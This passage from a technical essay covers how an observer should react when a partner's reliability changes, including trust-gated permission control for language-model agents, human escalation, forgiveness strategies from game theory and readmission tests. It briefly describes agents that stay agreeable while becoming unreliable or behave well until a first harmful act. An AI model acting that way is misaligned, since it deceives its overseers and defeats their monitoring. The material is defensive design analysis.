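The simplest response to a confirmed change is to drop the partner for good. Simulations by Parhizkar and colleagues showed that the observer then gains nothing when a partner recovers. If it drops partners without a second check, it also loses reliable ones. With *h* = 5, an observer that interacts once a day with each of ten reliable partners would lose half of them to false alarms in about four years.

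Graded permissions let the observer take away the dangerous tasks and keep the rest of the relationship. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, propose a way to do this automatically for language-model agents:

1. The system keeps five trust scores for each agent, covering its factual reliability, its behaviour, how well it keeps to its role, its social accountability and its institutional governance. Old evidence fades, and a failure can count for more than a success.
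2. A low score reduces the scores that depend on it. An agent that gets its facts wrong earns less credit for being cooperative.
3. The system combines the five results into one number that stays close to the lowest of them. It gives more weight to whichever kind of failure has recently done the most harm.
4. Each permission has its own limit. The agent keeps the permission only while the combined number, and any single score the permission requires, are high enough. The system recalculates after every interaction.

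The design targets an agent that stays agreeable while its answers become unreliable. A system that monitored only behaviour would leave this agent with all its permissions.

The test simulated one agent, using a random number generator rather than a language model to produce its successes and failures. At step 80 the agent's factual reliability fell from about 0.9 to 0.3, while its behaviour stayed good. Over 400 runs, the agent lost a high-risk permission after 3.1 steps on average. Nipu and colleagues argue that the method would work over the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, a similar standard from Google. They also name a recovery step for agents with very low scores, but they tested neither this step nor the method's use over those protocols.

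The speed of the revocation is a reason for caution, because honest agents would probably often lose the permission too. In the simulation, a failure counted three times as much as a success and the forgetting factor was 0.985. With these settings, three typical results after the collapse lower the score for factual reliability only from about 0.75 to 0.68. If that was enough to revoke the permission, the combined number must already have been close to the limit. An honest agent's score varies by 0.05 to 0.07 through chance alone, which is about the size of this drop. The paper gives no rate of false revocations.

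A score of this kind is slow to detect smaller changes. If an agent's reliability dropped from 0.9 to 0.7, a single score would take about 56 interactions to fall below the simulation's limit of 0.55, compared with 29 for a CUSUM with *h* = 5 to reach its threshold. An observer could instead tie permissions to the CUSUM, withholding the largest tasks when the sum reaches 3 and all but the smallest when it reaches 5. Neither version stops an agent that does everything well until its first harmful act, though the limits on its permissions cap the damage that act can do.

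### When to call a human

*Detecting and reacting to changes in reputation flows* (Ruohomaa, Hankalahti and Kutvonen, 2011) separates detecting a change from deciding how to respond. Its system, Pilarcos, helps companies' software services decide whether to work together. Pilarcos divides a partner's record into "reputation epochs", periods of consistent behaviour, and starts a new one when behaviour changes suddenly. It keeps the old epochs, so a service can rely on the latest one for routine decisions and consider the worst behaviour ever seen when it needs to be cautious.

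They tried this on four made-up records. In one, a partner did 50 tasks well and then failed every time. A score based on the whole record, with each failure counting three times as much as a success, took 17 failures to turn negative. A score based only on the new epoch turned negative after the first failure. But the rule that started the new epoch also reacted to every stray report in a noisy record. A more cautious rule starts a new epoch when contrary results outnumber normal ones by five, or when they form a majority over ten results. It did not react to the stray reports but still detected the longer changes.

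The cautious rule performs less well in the running example, where it would take nearly 100 interactions on average to detect the drop from 0.9 to 0.7 and would raise a false alarm about once in 18,000. A CUSUM with *h* = 7 has a similar false alarm rate but detects the drop in 42 interactions on average.

Pilarcos accepts a partner when the estimated risk is clearly tolerable and withdraws when it clearly isn't. It refers the decision to a human when the risk falls in between or the evidence is too scarce or unreliable. A growing number of epochs is another reason to involve a human, because it means the partner's behaviour fits no pattern the system can recognise. Ruohomaa and colleagues expect only a minority of cases to need a human. A person who gets too many may start approving them without looking.

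### Forgiveness when observations are noisy

Game theorists have used the repeated prisoner's dilemma to study how to respond to apparent cheating. In a common version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player using a well-known strategy called tit for tat cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move.

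When one of two tit-for-tat players cheats by mistake, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and they keep alternating. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically even when mistakes are extremely rare. A formula in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) gives a long-run average of 2.25 points instead of 3.

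As Grim (1996) recounts in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, Nowak and Sigmund showed in 1992 that tit for tat does not win in the end when errors occur at random. Generous tit for tat, which always returns cooperation but forgives a third of cheating, does better because it soon ends any cycle of retaliation that an error starts.

The figure of one third comes from the payoffs. A player who cheats once gains 2 points, by getting 5 instead of 3. If the other player then retaliates, the cheater loses 3 points in the next round, and cooperation resumes. With a forgiveness rate of *q*, the expected loss is 3 × (1 − *q*), which is less than 2 once *q* exceeds one third. Above that rate, occasional cheating scores more than steady cooperation, and if *q* exceeds one half, even constant cheating does.

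Too much forgiveness therefore rewards the opportunist, and the safe amount depends on the stakes. If cheating gained only 1 point, the observer could safely forgive two thirds of it, but if it gained 3, the observer could forgive none. A generous policy may suit late deliveries of cheap goods but would be reckless for large payments.

Never forgiving has its own cost. The strategy known as Grim stops cooperating forever after one betrayal, and in a population of Grim players who sometimes make mistakes the average payoff falls to 1. In a model with noise, Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, found three stable outcomes. Grim and constant cheating were two of them, and the third was a cooperative alliance led by a forgiving strategy. People behave in a similar way. In the noisy experiments of Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in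 *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, the players who did well in games that could sustain cooperation didn't retaliate at the first betrayal. (These players had only one opponent. An observer with other good partners loses less by walking away.)

#### Punishing a partner that has done nothing wrong

An observer may have to respond to an alarm even when it believes its partner is innocent. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed a cartel whose members agree to restrict output to keep the price high. The firms can't see each other's output, only the market price, which falls if someone cheats or if demand is weak. Whenever the price drops below an agreed level, all the firms return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the cartel.

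In equilibrium, no firm in this cartel ever cheats, and the firms know that every price war results from weak demand. They fight it anyway, because cheating would become profitable if they excused low prices. Unlike these firms, an observer can usually punish one suspect, but the observer faces the same problem, since a partner that expects every alarm to be excused has little reason to stay honest.

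The punishment can be temporary, as in the cartel. The next table shows how much extra profit would tempt the earlier partner to cheat if the observer suspended it after each alarm. This partner earns 1 per interaction, values each later interaction 5% less than the one before, and faces a CUSUM with *h* = 5.

| Length of suspension | Extra profit per interaction at which cheating pays |
|---|---|
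| 10 interactions | 0.12 |
| 20 interactions | 0.19 |
| 50 interactions | 0.27 |
| Permanent | 0.29 |

A suspension of 50 interactions deters almost as well as permanent exclusion, and an honest partner would lose only about 2% of its business to false alarms. Deterring a more patient partner would require a longer suspension.

Sometimes the two sides disagree about whether anything went wrong. Boerlijst and colleagues examine contrite tit for tat, a strategy in which a player that cheated by mistake accepts one retaliation without hitting back. This ends the quarrel if both players know who was at fault. If one player wrongly thinks the other cheated, each believes it is in the right and the feud continues. Signed delivery receipts, or other records that both sides accept, would show which side was mistaken in many of these disputes, so that side could admit it.

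### Letting a partner return

How the observer should treat the old evidence depends on the cause. Once a fault is repaired, the failures it produced come from a system that no longer exists. The record from before the fault is relevant again if the partner has gone back to the same software, which attestation can confirm. If the repair changed a lot, the observer might count 100 old interactions as ten. A record of 90 successes and 10 failures then counts as 9 and 1, which gives a Beta score of 10/12, or 0.83, that new results can quickly change.

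After a compromise, the observer should discard everything recorded since the estimated change point, and perhaps some of the earlier record, because an intruder may have been present long before the first failure. The observer should keep the whole record after a betrayal, because the failures show what the partner does when tempted and the earlier good behavior may have been part of the plan.

The partner should then show that the cause is gone. After a fault, this means passing tests under the conditions that caused the failures. After a compromise, the partner needs clean software, new keys and a fix for the vulnerability the intruder used. Otherwise the intruder can return, as it might with *DynaTrust*'s replacement agents. Opportunism leaves nothing to repair, so the partner has to change its incentives, for example by paying compensation or a deposit. This is consistent with an evolutionary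 model in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, where forgiveness is viable if apologies are sincere. The model examines this by varying what an apology costs.

The partner's performance also has to recover. To test this, the observer can reverse the signs of the CUSUM's scores, so that each success adds 0.25 and each failure subtracts 1.10. The sum is no longer reset at zero. The observer readmits the partner if the sum reaches +2.94, when the results are 19 times as probable at a success rate of 0.9 as at 0.7, and rejects it if the sum reaches −2.94. The chance of readmitting a partner whose success rate is still 0.7 is then about 5% at most, as is the chance of rejecting one whose rate is back to 0.9. A partner that has fully recovered needs about 25 tasks on average to be readmitted, and at least 12.

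The first tasks given to a returning partner should be small. If the observer is willing to risk $50 in total and its alarm takes about 16 interactions to detect a failure, it should start with tasks worth about $3 and raise the limit in stages. It should also use a lower alarm threshold than before, because a recently repaired partner is more likely to fail again. If a relapse comes once in 500 interactions instead of once in 5,000, the best threshold in the $20 example falls from 6.3 to about 4.

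A trial period of this kind can detect faults, but it gives little evidence about an opportunistic agent, which has no reason to cheat on a $3 task. However well the trial goes, the value of any task given to such an agent should stay below what the agent would lose by cheating, including any deposit.

All of this assumes that the observer recognises the partner when it returns. Pilarcos requires anyone who signs a contract to have a persistent identity. Where agents can change names freely, the observer has to give every newcomer the same low limit as a returning cheat, because otherwise the cheat will come back under a new name to get a higher one.
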